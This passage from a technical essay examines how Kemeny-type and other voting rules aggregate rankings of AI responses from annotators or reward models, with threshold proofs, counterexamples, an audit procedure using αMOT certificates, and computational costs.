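The Borda and Kemeny rules differ at smaller majorities. Suppose three of four reward models rank X first and Y second among five responses, while the fourth ranks Y first and X last. The Borda rule gives Y 13 points and X 12. The Kemeny rule puts X first, because three quarters of the models rank it above each of the others. That share is below the 0.8 needed to settle the order of a single pair among five candidates, but it is enough here because X has it in all of its comparisons.

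### When several majorities are large

The cycle of four in the rotating profile depends on two close votes, the ties between A and C and between B and D. If every pair of candidates had a majority above 2/3, there could be no cycle of any length. If there were one, a shortest cycle with more than three links would contain two candidates that are not next to each other. One would beat the other, and either result would complete a shorter cycle. A shortest cycle would therefore have three links, but the majorities in a three-link cycle can't all exceed 2/3. With no cycles, the majorities form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking.

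Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier point out in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation* that a majority of exactly 2/3 is not enough to settle the order of two responses. In the three-voter cycle from the previous section, every majority is two to one, so any ranking must go against at least one of them.

A panel of annotators will usually be closely split on some pairs of responses, and a Kemeny ranking can then overrule majorities above 2/3 on other pairs. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) gives an election in which every Kemeny ranking overrules at least one such majority. It also states that a Kemeny ranking never overrules more of these majorities than there are pairs without one. In the four-voter profile, two pairs are tied and each Kemeny ranking overrules one majority of 3/4. This limit is useful if close votes are rare, but it doesn't determine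 which large majorities will be overruled.

### The three-quarters rule

Betzler and colleagues call a candidate x *non-dirty* at level s if, for every other candidate y, at least a share s of the voters agree on the order of x and y. They prove that if x is non-dirty at level 3/4, every Kemeny ranking orders x and each other candidate as the majority does. This fixes x's exact position, so if five candidates beat x, it comes sixth.

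The 3/4 threshold does not rise with the number of responses, unlike the threshold for a single pair. With 20 responses, settling the order of a single pair takes a majority above 95%. But if at least 75% of voters agree on each of a response's 19 comparisons, its position is guaranteed, however they rank the other 19 against one another.

The threshold is 3/4 because two majorities of that size must share at least half the voters. If 3/4 of the voters rank p above x and 3/4 rank x above q, at least half do both and therefore rank p above q. So any candidate that beats x by this much at least ties with any candidate that x beats by this much.

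Now suppose a Kemeny ranking contains the stretch y > K > x, although at least 3/4 of the voters rank x above y. Divide K into P, the candidates that beat x, and Q, the candidates that x beats. Then rearrange the stretch as

$$P > x > y > Q$$

keeping the existing order within P and within Q. This puts x above y and above everything in Q, and each of those changes saves at least half a disagreement per voter. It also puts the members of P above y and above all of Q, which costs nothing because of the overlap. The total falls, so the original was not a Kemeny ranking. The mirror image of this argument covers a candidate that beats x but stands below it.

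In their 2025 paper, Phung and Hamel observe that the two sides need not both reach 3/4. If every response that beats x does so with a share of at least α, and x beats every other response with a share of at least β, then α + β ≥ 3/2 is enough, because the two majorities overlap in a share of at least α + β − 1, which is at least 1/2. For example, a response that everyone ranks below a few favourites needs only a bare majority over each of the rest.

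With an odd number of voters, the rule adds nothing to the extended Condorcet criterion. The overlap is then more than half, so every candidate that beats x also beats every candidate that x beats, and the criterion already gives P > x > Q for the whole list. Betzler and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of the criterion that allows ties and preserves at least one Kemeny ranking.

But to apply the three-quarters rule to one response out of 20, a developer needs only the 19 shares for that response, not all 190. The rule also fixes the order in every Kemeny ranking when some pairs tie. Suppose two voters rank A > B > C > D, one ranks D > A > B > C and one ranks C > D > A > B. A and B both tie with D, so the strict form of the criterion doesn't separate them. The threshold for one pair doesn't apply to C's comparisons either, because each majority is exactly 3/4 and must be larger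 than that when there are four candidates. But C is non-dirty at level 3/4, so it comes below A and B and above D. All the voters rank A above B, so the only Kemeny ranking is A > B > C > D.

The rule is sure to settle part of the ranking only if the panel agrees quite closely. A bound by Betzler and colleagues, cited by Phung and Hamel, guarantees at least m − 16d/3 non-dirty candidates at level 3/4 among m candidates, where d is the average number of pairs on which two voters disagree. With four responses, this ensures one such candidate only if d is below 0.75, or one eighth of the six pairs. With ten responses, voters can disagree about no more than 4% of pairs for the same guarantee to hold. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues compared disagreed about more than 20%. The bound describes the worst case, so a panel with that much disagreement may still have some non-dirty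 candidates, but they are not guaranteed.

### Lower levels for short lists

With few candidates, a level somewhat below 3/4 is enough. For s < 3/4, the candidates in P may lose to those in Q, but only narrowly. The overlap is now 2s − 1, so putting a member of P above y or above a member of Q costs at most 3 − 4s disagreements per voter. If P has b members and Q has a members, the rearrangement saves at least

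$$(a+1)\bigl[(2s-1)-b(3-4s)\bigr]$$

disagreements per voter. Since b is at most m − 2, this is positive whenever

$$s>\frac{3m-5}{4m-6}$$

This is the equal-sided case of a theorem in Phung and Hamel's 2025 paper. The level must exceed 0.667 for three candidates, 0.700 for four, 0.714 for five, 0.722 for six and 0.735 for ten. This threshold approaches 3/4 as the number of candidates grows. Unlike the three-quarters rule, this version can settle positions that the extended Condorcet criterion leaves open, because a member of P may now lose to a member of Q.

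A construction by Betzler and colleagues shows that the formula can't be improved. Here it is with seven reward models, two responses X and Y, and several drafts that every model ranks next to each other and in the same order:

- two models rank X > Y > drafts
- three models rank drafts > X > Y
- two models rank Y > drafts > X

Five of the seven models rank X above Y, and five rank each draft above X. X is therefore non-dirty at level 5/7, or about 0.714, for any number of drafts, but the result still depends on that number. The table gives the total disagreements for the two best arrangements.

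| Drafts | Candidates | Drafts > X > Y | Y > drafts > X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 26 | 25 |

With two drafts, the 5/7 majority exceeds the required 0.7, so X finishes above Y. With three, 5/7 equals the required level, and the two arrangements tie. With four, Y moves from last place to first, although no model's ranking of X relative to Y has changed.

The drafts could be near-copies of one response, as happens when a developer samples several times from the same language model. Each copy adds another narrow majority for Y over a draft, and together these outweigh the majority for X over Y. Removing duplicates before aggregating would therefore be sensible, since the number of samples should hardly affect whether a majority of five to two decides the order of X and Y.

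The published versions of these results need careful reading. In their workshop paper, Betzler and colleagues argue that every level between 2/3 and 3/4 fails, using only two extra candidates. Two are enough only for levels below 0.7, and higher levels need more. In their 2024 abstract, Phung and Hamel give a different formula for short lists, with 14 candidates and a level of 0.74 as the example. That example is exactly at the boundary, where the guarantee fails. With twelve drafts and groups of 13, 24 and 13 voters in place of the two, three and two above, X is non-dirty at level 0.74, but both arrangements have 481 disagreements, so one Kemeny ranking puts Y above X.

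### The rules applied to the seven-model profile

The seven-model profile from the first section provides a test of all these rules.

| Rule | Requirement | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, four candidates | share above 0.75 | B and C above D |
| Three-quarters rule | all of a candidate's shares at least 0.75 | nothing |
| Unequal sides | α + β at least 1.5 | D last |
| Short-list rule, four candidates | all of a candidate's shares above 0.70 | B second and D last |
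| Extended Condorcet criterion | majorities between two groups | D last |

Only 5/7 of the models rank A above D, which is too few for the one-pair threshold or the three-quarters rule. The rule with unequal sides still puts D last. D beats no other response, so β can be 1, and α = 5/7 is then more than enough. The extended Condorcet criterion also puts D last.

The short-list rule settles the rest of the order. A beats B with a share of 5/7, and B beats C with 5/7 and D with 7/7. All three shares exceed 0.70, so B must rank below A and above C and D. Since D is last, the only possible Kemeny ranking is A > B > C > D.

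Combining the extended Condorcet criterion with the threshold for one pair gives the same ranking. The criterion puts D last, so A, B and C are neighbours in every Kemeny ranking. By local independence, their order is then a Kemeny ranking of those three alone, which lowers the threshold for one pair from 3/4 to 2/3. The shares of 5/7 for A over B and for B over C exceed this lower threshold. Removing D is safe because the criterion has already separated it from the rest. A developer can't simply discard weak responses in general, because removing a candidate from the middle of a cycle can change the order of the others.

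None of these rules settles the order of A and C directly, because only four of the seven models agree on it. Those four rank C above A, but the two larger majorities put A above B and B above C, so A ranks above C.

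## Measuring how far a rule falls short of a criterion

A Condorcet winner comes first in every Kemeny ranking, however narrow its majorities. Many other rules lack this property, but some come much closer to it than others. We can measure how close a rule comes by finding how large a candidate's majority against every rival must be to guarantee that the candidate wins. Courtin, Martin and Tchantcho (2015) took this approach in *Positional rules and q-Condorcet consistency* for rules that award points for each position, such as the Borda rule.

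Finding the exact threshold requires a proof that every share above some level is enough, and a profile in which a share at that level, or just below it, is not enough. If there is a gap between the level in the proof and the share in the profile, the threshold lies somewhere in that gap.

### Counting triples as well as pairs

The 3-wise Kemeny rule is a good test case because it differs from the ordinary rule in only one respect. Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, define the distance between two rankings r and v by looking at every set S of two or three candidates and counting the sets whose highest-ranked member differs:

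$$d_3(r,v)=\#\{S:\ |S|\in\{2,3\},\ \mathrm{top}_S(r)\neq\mathrm{top}_S(v)\}$$

The rule returns a ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. It is the ordinary Kemeny rule if the distance counts only pairs, and the k-wise rule if the distance counts sets of up to k candidates.

A disagreement near the top counts for more when there are more candidates. Swapping the last two candidates in a ranking changes the winner of one pair and no triples, while swapping the first two changes the winner of one pair and all m − 2 triples that contain both. With 20 candidates, the swap at the top therefore counts 19 times as much. In the seven-model profile, A > B > C > D still has the fewest disagreements under this weighting, with 10 on pairs and 12 on triples.

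The idea comes from *Assent-maximizing social choice* (Baldiga and Green, 2013). Suppose a group must agree on a ranking before it knows which candidates will be available, and will then choose the highest-ranked available candidate. A voter disagrees with the outcome if they would have chosen someone else from the available set. If that set always has two members, minimizing the expected disagreement gives the ordinary Kemeny rule. A developer who takes the highest-ranked draft that passes a safety filter is in a similar position, and often more than two drafts pass. A developer who uses the ranking only to label pairs for training has less reason to care about triples.

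The 3-wise rule also has the practical advantage of producing fewer ties. When Gilbert and colleagues simulated 50 voters ranking six candidates almost at random, the ordinary rule gave 3.0 equally good rankings on average, and the 3-wise rule gave 1.2.

### A Condorcet winner that loses

The 3-wise rule is neutral and consistent, so by Young and Levenglick's theorem it must violate the Condorcet property for neighbours. It also fails the ordinary Condorcet criterion. Gilbert and colleagues show this with an example from Baldiga and Green, in which 100 voters rank three candidates:

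- 49 voters rank X > Y > Z
- 48 voters rank Z > Y > X
- 3 voters rank Y > Z > X

Y beats X by 51 to 49 and Z by 52 to 48, but the 3-wise rule returns X > Y > Z, with 201 disagreements. The best ranking that starts with Y has 243, mostly because 97 voters would not choose Y from the full set of three. Gilbert and colleagues consider the rule's result reasonable, since X is the first choice of 49 voters and Y of only three. One could reply that 51 voters rank X last. The rule gives a lot of weight to first places and little to how the other voters rank a candidate.

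The 3-wise Kemeny rule's result is harder to defend in an 11-voter example by Phung and Hamel. Five voters rank Z > T > X > Y, two rank Y > T > X > Z, two rank X > Y > T > Z and two rank T > X > Y > Z. The only 3-wise Kemeny ranking is Z > T > X > Y, although six voters put Z last.

Larger majorities can lose as well. In another of their examples, 43 voters rank nine candidates:

- 15 voters rank X > Y > the other seven
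- 13 voters rank Y > X > the other seven, in the same order
- 15 voters submit the exact reverse of the first ranking

Y beats every other candidate with 28 of the 43 votes, or 65%. But the only 3-wise Kemeny ranking is the first one, with X on top. It has 1,904 disagreements, and the ranking that swaps X and Y has 1,905. The swap would remove 13 disagreements on the pair itself, but it would add two on each of the seven triples made up of X, Y and one other candidate, because 15 voters have X on top and only 13 have Y.

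### How large a share is enough

Phung and Hamel prove that a candidate comes first in every 3-wise Kemeny ranking if its share against each rival exceeds

$$\frac{3m-5}{4m-6}$$

This is 0.7 for four candidates and approaches 3/4 as the number of candidates grows, so a share of 3/4 is always enough. (The ordinary Kemeny rule has the same formula for fixing a candidate's position on a short list.) Their claim that 2/3 may not be enough, which their 2024 abstract repeats, rests on profiles in which a candidate loses with a share below 2/3 but arbitrarily close to it. But a more careful count shows that 2/3 is enough.

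Suppose x has a share of at least w against every other candidate. Any ranking that doesn't put x first has the form L > y > x > R, with some y directly above x. Swapping x and y changes the top candidate only in the pair {x, y} and the triples {x, y, z} with z in R. On the pair, the swap reduces disagreements per voter by at least 2w − 1. On each triple, it reduces them by the share of voters who rank x first among the three minus the share who rank y first.

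- At most 1 − w of the voters rank y above x, and at most 1 − w rank z above x. So at least 2w − 1 have x on top.
- Everyone who has y on top ranks y above x, so they make up at most 1 − w.

Each triple therefore saves at least (2w − 1) − (1 − w) = 3w − 2. Phung and Hamel get only 4w − 3, because they allow for every voter who doesn't put x on top putting y there. Some of these voters may put z on top, and those who do disagree with the ranking both before and after the swap.

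The total saving is at least

$$(2w-1)+|R|\,(3w-2)$$

If w is 2/3 or more, this is positive for any R, so the original ranking was not a 3-wise Kemeny ranking. If w is smaller, the worst case is an R with m − 2 members, and the saving is still positive when

$$w>\frac{2m-3}{3m-4}$$

This threshold is exact for every m from three upwards, which we can show by changing the numbers of voters in the nine-candidate example. Let m − 1 voters rank X > Y > the rest, let m − 1 submit the reverse, and let m − 2 rank Y > X > the rest. Y's share against every rival is then (2m − 3)/(3m − 4), and the rankings X > Y > the rest and Y > X > the rest have the same number of disagreements. No other ranking with Y on top does better, because a majority of the voters order the remaining candidates in the same way, and the 3-wise rule also adopts a ranking that a majority submits. So at least one 3-wise Kemeny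 ranking does not put Y first. For four candidates, this is Phung and Hamel's own example, with a share of 5/8. Their three-candidate example has a share of 3/5, which also matches the formula.

| Candidates | Phung and Hamel's bound | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.731 | 0.650 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.652 |
| 20 | 0.743 | 0.661 |

In the example with 43 voters, Y's share is 0.651, just below the threshold for nine candidates and just above the one for eight. If we remove any one of the seven low candidates, Y must come first.

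Each pair in the formula can be read as an election that a bare majority decides, and each triple as a three-way election by first choices, in which a candidate needs a share of 2/3 against each rival to be sure of winning. The threshold for the whole rule lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and moves towards 2/3 as the ratio of triples to pairs grows. The same count for sets of up to k candidates shows that a share of 1 − 1/k against every rival is enough under the k-wise rule.

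For small panels, the gap between the two rules is narrow. With three voters, any majority is at least 2/3, so a Condorcet winner always comes first under the 3-wise rule too. With seven voters, five votes against each rival guarantee first place, so a Condorcet winner might miss it only if it beats some rival by just four votes to three.

### Groups and positions

The 3-wise rule also fails the Smith criterion and the extended Condorcet criterion, since both imply the Condorcet criterion. Phung and Hamel show that a version of each holds with a threshold of 3/4. If every member of a group has a share of at least 3/4 against every candidate outside it, and the group contains at most (m + 4)/3 of the m candidates, then the group takes the top places in every 3-wise Kemeny ranking. The group can have up to four members when there are 10 responses, and up to eight when there are 20.

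The paper's summary table omits the size condition, so it is easy to overlook. The proof needs the condition when it moves a member x of the group above an outsider y. On a triple {x, y, z} where z is another outsider, the move removes at least a quarter of a disagreement per voter. If z belongs to the group, most voters may rank it first, and the move can then add up to a quarter of a disagreement per voter. With too many such members, the proof no longer works, although the result may still hold.

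For the position of a single candidate, the three-quarters rule of Betzler and colleagues carries over only to short lists. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, show that it holds for up to five candidates and can fail from six onwards. For longer lists they offer a 5/6 rule with extra conditions. Take a candidate x for which at least 5/6 of the voters agree on every comparison, and a 3-wise Kemeny ranking in which all b candidates that beat x already stand above it. If c candidates stand below x in that ranking and

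$$b(b-4)\le 3c$$

then x stands above every candidate it beats. The inequality always holds when b is at most four, and the rule needs no such condition when there are at most six candidates in total. But one has to know beforehand that the stronger candidates are above x, whereas the ordinary three-quarters rule establishes both halves of the order by itself.

A majority on one pair has to be very large to settle that pair's order. Phung and Hamel state a threshold of 1 − 1/(m² − 3m + 4), which is 0.875 for four candidates. Their proof reuses the inequality from their argument for the ordinary rule, which is missing a factor of 2. With the factor restored, the same argument gives 1 − 1/(m² − 2m + 2), which is 0.9 for four candidates and 0.988 for ten. The lower threshold may still be correct, but their proof doesn't establish it.

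### Weak candidates can change the winner

Under the ordinary Kemeny rule, removing candidates from outside the Smith set never changes the winner. One might hope that the 3-wise rule has this property at least when the excluded candidates lose by three to one. Phung and Hamel show that it doesn't. In their example P is a block of three responses in a fixed order, and W is another such block:

- one voter ranks W > Y > X > P
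- one voter ranks X > P > Y > W
- one voter ranks P > Y > X > W
- one voter ranks Y > X > P > W

Three of the four voters rank X, Y and all of P above all of W. With W included, the only 3-wise Kemeny ranking is X > P > Y > W. It has 114 disagreements, one fewer than Y > X > P > W. Without W, Y > X > P wins by 25 disagreements to 30.

The first voter causes the change. The voters split two to two between Y and a member of P, and the first voter favours Y. On a triple that also contains a member of W, this voter's top choice is the member of W, so their support for Y over the member of P no longer counts. That leaves two voters for the member of P and one for Y. There are nine such triples, enough to overturn the result.

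Phung and Hamel see the higher thresholds as an advantage because, they argue, making it harder to win makes a rule harder to manipulate. But their examples suggest a different weakness, which is that anyone who can add weak responses to the list may be able to change which response comes first without changing any voter's opinion of the serious contenders. They even recommend adding weak candidates to meet the conditions of the 5/6 rule.

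### Mutual majorities under other rules

To compare a wider range of rules, we need a criterion that is meaningful for all of them. Kondratev and Nesterov (2019), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, use the mutual majority. Suppose more than a share q of the voters put the same k candidates in their top k places, in any order. They ask how large q must be to guarantee that one of these k candidates wins.

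Suppose 57% of annotators prefer three similar responses to two others but disagree about which of the three is best, so the three get 20%, 19% and 18% of the first places. The other two get 22% and 21%. Under the *plurality rule*, which counts only first places, the response with 22% wins. In general, if a share q of annotators prefer k responses to all the others, those k may split the first places equally and get q/k each, while a single rival gets the remaining 1 − q. One of the k responses is certain to win only if q is above k/(k + 1), which is 75% when k is three. A developer who asks annotators only for the best of several responses and counts the answers is using the plurality rule, and has this problem whenever some of the responses are near-copies.

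*Simpson's rule* chooses the candidate whose worst share in any pairwise comparison is highest. It can reject all the favourites when they form a cycle. If the voters' rankings of the k favourites rotate as in the previous section, each favourite has a worst share of only 1/k, while a rival supported by everyone outside the mutual majority gets a share of 1 − q against each of them. The rival can win if 1 − q is larger than 1/k, so the threshold is 1 − 1/k.

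The *Condorcet least-reversal rule* chooses the candidate that would need the fewest pairwise votes changed to become a Condorcet winner. Kondratev and Nesterov find that it comes close to meeting the criterion at a bare majority, since its threshold never exceeds 5/8. The Kemeny rule does meet the criterion at a bare majority, because the Smith set then lies inside the favoured group. The 3-wise rule doesn't. In the example with 11 voters, six put T, X and Y in the top three places, but Z won.

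| Rule | Criterion | Share needed | Side conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-wise Kemeny | winner of every comparison comes first | above (2m − 3)/(3m − 4); 2/3 always suffices | none |
| 3-wise Kemeny | group takes the top places | at least 3/4 | at most (m + 4)/3 members |
| 3-wise Kemeny | one candidate's position | at least 3/4 | at most five candidates |
| 3-wise Kemeny | candidate stands above all it beats | at least 5/6 | stronger candidates already above it; b(b − 4) ≤ 3c |
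| Kemeny | mutual majority | above 1/2 | none |
| Condorcet least-reversal | mutual majority | above (5k − 2)/(8k) | even k; slightly different for odd k |
| Plurality with a runoff | mutual majority | above k/(k + 2), and at least a majority | more than one candidate outside the group |
| Simpson | mutual majority | above (k − 1)/k | k of at least 2 |
| Plurality | mutual majority | above k/(k + 1) | none |
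| Borda | mutual majority | above (2m − k − 1)/(2m) | none |

A low threshold is not always desirable. Kondratev and Nesterov treat it as a measure of the majority's power over everyone else, and they decline to say which rule is best. The order of the rules by threshold also depends on k, the number of responses that the majority favours over the rest. With ten responses, the supporters of a single favourite need more than 90% of the votes to guarantee that it wins under the Borda rule, but only a bare majority under plurality. To block a single response that they all rank last (k = 9), voters need only a bare majority under Borda, but more than 90% under plurality. The second comparison matters more for a developer who is mainly worried about a harmful response coming first.

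### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold describes only the worst possible profile, so two rules with the same threshold may fail at very different rates. Courtin, Martin and Moyouwou (2013), in *The q-Condorcet efficiency of positional rules*, calculated how often three rules succeed with three candidates and very many voters. They counted a success when no candidate beat the winner with a share of q or more, and they treated every combination of vote totals for the six possible rankings as equally probable. The third rule, *instant-runoff voting*, eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and then holds a majority vote between the remaining two.

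| Rule | Threshold | q just above 0.50 | q = 0.54 | q = 0.57 | q = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2/3 | 82.9% | 92.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Borda | 2/3 | 85.7% | 94.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Instant-runoff | 3/4 | 90.9% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

Instant-runoff voting has the worst threshold of the three rules, but it is the least likely to choose a candidate whom a bare majority would reject. No rule could reach 100% in the bare-majority column, because one sixteenth of these profiles have a cycle and every candidate loses to another. By q = 0.57 the Borda rule does better than instant-runoff voting, and at 0.60 instant-runoff voting does slightly worse than plurality. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a rule treats narrow majorities, which are probably more common than large ones when annotators disagree.

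The percentages depend on the assumption that all vote totals are equally likely. They would be different for a panel of reward models that tend to agree, but the thresholds would stay the same.

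## Checking the guarantees on an actual panel

A developer who has collected the rankings knows the actual margins, which often settle the order of pairs that no threshold can. The audit below identifies the parts of a Kemeny ranking that the panel's votes force. It combines published theorems but is not an established practice.

### The steps of an audit

1. Remove near-copies from the list of responses, then ask every voter for a complete ranking of the rest.
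2. Compute the margin for every pair.
3. Find the *finest extended Condorcet partition*, which has as many groups as possible while every member of each group beats every member of all later groups. The first group is the Smith set.
4. Apply the supermajority rules inside each group.
5. Apply αMOT, a test that uses the actual margins, to the pairs that remain open. Repeat it until it settles nothing new.
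6. List the certified pairs, with the rule that certifies each one, and the open pairs.

With an odd number of voters, the third step only requires sorting the responses by how many others they beat and adding up wins. There is a boundary below the top k of m responses exactly when those k responses have k(k − 1)/2 + k(m − k) wins in total. They can win at most k(k − 1)/2 comparisons among themselves, so to reach this total each of them must also beat all m − k others.

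Local independence allows the fourth step to treat each group as a smaller election. In a group of three responses, Phung and Hamel's one-pair rule only requires a share above 2/3, even if the whole list has 20 responses.

The nearest existing practice is the way *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark for reward models. Four AI judges scored and ranked responses from ten language models. A program then searched for the longest list of responses, in one judge's order, in which at least three of the four judges supported the order of every pair. Two people checked each list, and the benchmark kept the 1,002 that both accepted. If support means a strictly higher score, every majority in such a list exceeds 2/3, so the list is the only Kemeny ranking of its responses. But the program reaches this agreement by dropping contested responses, whereas an audit keeps them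 and marks the disputed pairs as open.

### A test that uses the actual margins

In 2025, Phung and Hamel published αMOT, which sharpens the Major Order Theorem (MOT) that Hamel and Milosz proved in 2020.

The proof of the one-pair threshold averaged the savings from two moves, y down past x and x up past y. αMOT allows any weighted average, since at least one move must help if any such average is positive. We don't know in advance which candidates lie between y and x, so the test uses a set Z of all those that might, and counts each one only if it works against x. Writing M(x,y) for the margin of x over y in votes, every Kemeny ranking puts x above y if

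$$M(x,y)\;>\;\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\sum_{z\in Z}\max\bigl(0,\;\alpha M(y,z)+(1-\alpha)M(z,x)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the *interference*. At first, Z contains all the other candidates. A candidate leaves Z once the audit certifies it above y or below x, because it can then no longer lie between them. Each certificate can therefore help settle further pairs, so the fifth step repeats the test.

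The best α is easy to find because the sum is piecewise linear, with its minimum at 0, at 1 or where one of the terms changes sign. Phung and Hamel show that whole-number arithmetic is enough for the comparison, so rounding errors can't produce a false certificate.

With α fixed at one half, the test becomes MOT. The interference from each z is then the number of voters who rank y > z > x minus the number who rank x > z > y, or zero if the difference is negative. Both tests need only the margins.

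### Two panels

In the seven-model profile, A, B and C each beat two responses and D beats none. The top three have six wins in total, which equals 3 + 3 × 1, so there is a boundary above D.

For A over B, only C can now interfere. B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 1, so the interference is the minimum of 3α + (1 − α), which is 1. The margin of 3 is larger. For B over C, only A can interfere, and the interference is again 1 against a margin of 3. The audit report looks like this:

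| Order | Margin | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C above D | 3, 7 and 7 | partition |
| A above B | 3 | share of 5/7 in a group of three; interference 1 |
| B above C | 3 | share of 5/7 in a group of three; interference 1 |
| A above C | −1 | follows from the two rows above |

This certifies the whole ranking without any search.

The audit is less conclusive for the earlier panel of 19 voters. In that panel, A beats B by 5, B beats C and D by 5 each, C and D beat A by 3 each, and C beats D by 1. All four candidates are in the Smith set, and the largest share is 12/19, or 0.63, which is below every threshold. αMOT still certifies B > C > D. The interference is 10/3 for B over C and 3 for B over D, both below the margins of 5. The interference for C over D is zero, so a majority of ten to nine is enough.

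The tests leave A's position open. A beats B by 5 against an interference of 6, and C and D each beat A by 3 against an interference of 5. But only four rankings are now possible, one for each place A could take. With A in first, second, third and last place, they have 52, 57, 54 and 51 disagreements. The last has the fewest, so A comes last in every Kemeny ranking. A pair that the tests leave open may therefore still have a definite order.

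Certificates can also divide the candidates into smaller groups. In an example by Phung and Hamel with four voters and eight candidates, the extended Condorcet criterion separates only the last candidate from the other seven. The certificates from αMOT split those seven into groups of four, two and one, and each group can then be ranked separately.

The same paper describes a variant, αMOTe, that also uses pairs whose margin exactly equals the interference. The extra constraints hold in at least one Kemeny ranking but perhaps not in all. The variant is useful for finding a Kemeny ranking quickly, but an audit should treat the order of those pairs as undecided.

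### The cost of an exact answer

Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with four voters, so the difficulty comes from the number of responses. The number of possible rankings grows from 40,320 for eight responses, which a computer can check one by one, to 479 million for twelve.

Dynamic programming can handle more responses. The best order of a set of responses is the best order of all but one of them, followed by the one left out, so a program can work up from small sets to large ones. Sixteen responses have only 65,536 subsets, and 20 have about a million.

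For longer lists, one can use integer programming. The program has a variable c(x,y) for each ordered pair, equal to 1 if x is above y and 0 otherwise, and minimizes the total disagreement subject to

$$c(x,y)+c(y,x)=1,\qquad c(x,y)+c(y,z)+c(z,x)\ge 1$$

The second condition excludes cycles. With 100 candidates there are 323,400 such conditions, but each certified pair fixes a variable in advance, and the partition splits the problem into smaller ones.

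Phung and Hamel tested the combination against Gurobi, a commercial solver, which also received the ordinary extended Condorcet partition. Their artificial panels had 100 candidates and 5 to 20 voters drawn from the Mallows model. Certificates helped most when voters ordered neighbouring candidates correctly 53–54% of the time. Such voters agree with the correct ranking on about 85–90% of all pairs, since they seldom confuse candidates that are far apart. In this range the solver finished on average 100–600 times faster with αMOT and 200–1,000 times faster with αMOTe. With nearly random votes, the speedup fell to 1.5–6 times.

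These figures leave out the time spent finding the certificates, which matters for short lists. On real rankings of 81 to 120 candidates with moderate disagreement, the whole process took about 0.11 seconds on average, compared with 5.3 seconds for the baseline. On rankings of 20 to 80 candidates with little disagreement, it took about 0.016 seconds, twice as long as the baseline. The method solved all but four of the real instances within the 300-second limit on solving time, and some of those it solved had around 1,000 candidates.

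The remaining pairs can be hard to rank even when most pairs are certified. On artificial panels with 500 candidates and the most disagreement tested at that size, αMOT certified 94% of pairs, but the largest remaining group had 499 candidates on average.

An exact Kemeny ranking is fast enough to compute for most AI panels. Developers often compare 4 to 16 responses to a prompt, and dynamic programming handles that many easily.

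### Why a close approximation can lose a guarantee

Fast approximation algorithms aim for a total disagreement close to the minimum. But a ranking can get very close and still violate a guarantee, because the guarantees hold only for rankings that reach the minimum. In the panel of 19 voters, A > B > C > D has 52 disagreements, 2% more than the minimum of 51, but it puts A first instead of last.

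A ranking that is close to the Kemeny optimum can fail even the Condorcet criterion. Suppose 101 annotators rank ten responses, and the Condorcet winner beats the second-place response by 51 votes to 50. Swapping the two adds only one disagreement out of 4,545 pairwise judgements.

Sampling causes a similar problem. *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings* (2023) points out that shares estimated from randomly chosen comparisons yield only an approximate Kemeny ranking. If each estimate is within ε of the true share, the ranking can have up to εm(m − 1) more disagreements per voter than the minimum. With eight responses and errors of up to five percentage points, that is up to 2.8 extra disagreements per voter, out of 28 pairs. An audit of sampled comparisons should therefore certify a pair only if it passes with the least favourable margins that the sampling error allows.

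A developer can repair a fast heuristic's ranking with little extra computation by moving single responses to better places until no such move reduces the total. The extended Condorcet criterion, the one-pair threshold and αMOT then hold even if the result is not a Kemeny ranking, because their proofs move only one candidate at a time. The short-list rule may still fail, because its proof rearranges several candidates at once.

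### A greedy Kemeny step in reinforcement learning

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Kemeny heuristic to compute rewards for training language models. Its judge is a generative reward model, which compares two responses in writing and then picks the better one. A common score for such a judge is the probability it assigns to its verdict. After written reasoning, this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it hardly distinguishes a slightly better response from a much better one.

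Their alternative, Ranking-based Reward Construction, uses only the verdicts. In the version called self-competitive ranking, the model in training produces eight responses to a prompt, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. Each response earns 0.1 points for every response ranked below it. In the version with voting, the judge makes each comparison eight times, which takes 224 calls per prompt. If the majorities form a cycle, a greedy heuristic resolves it.

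The heuristic comes from *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation* (Davenport and Kalagnanam, 2004). It orders the pair with the largest margin as the majority prefers, adds any orderings that follow by transitivity, and repeats with the undecided pair that has the next largest margin. Voting theorists call this procedure *ranked pairs*.

Ranked pairs keeps several of the Kemeny rule's guarantees. The algorithm in *RRC* omits the separate step that Davenport and Kalagnanam use to enforce the extended Condorcet criterion, but the criterion still holds. If every member of X beats every member of Y, the procedure never fixes an order that puts a member of Y directly above a member of X, so X finishes above Y. The one-pair threshold also holds when the votes come from complete rankings. Only a chain of majorities at least as large could overrule a majority above 1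 − 1/m, and together they would form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 1 − 1/m, which is impossible.

The certificates from αMOT may not hold for a ranking produced by ranked pairs. Suppose that, in a panel of 21 voters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats D by 5 votes each, while C beats A and D beats both A and B by 3 votes each. Ranked pairs fixes the three larger margins first and returns A > B > C > D. But the interference for D over A is only 2, so D must be above A in every Kemeny ranking. The only Kemeny ranking is C > D > A > B, with 56 disagreements instead of 60. With eight responses, dynamic programming only has to consider 256 subsets, so the developers could use the exact Kemeny rule with very little computation.

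The judge considers each pair separately, so even unanimous verdicts could form a cycle, and the guarantees that require complete rankings don't apply. The extended Condorcet criterion and αMOT still apply because they require only margins. The eight votes on a pair come from the same model and may share its errors. A four-to-four tie goes to whichever response is listed first.

The table gives results on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with an older GPT-4 model's. All rows use the larger, eight-billion-parameter reward model and a trained model that reasons before answering.

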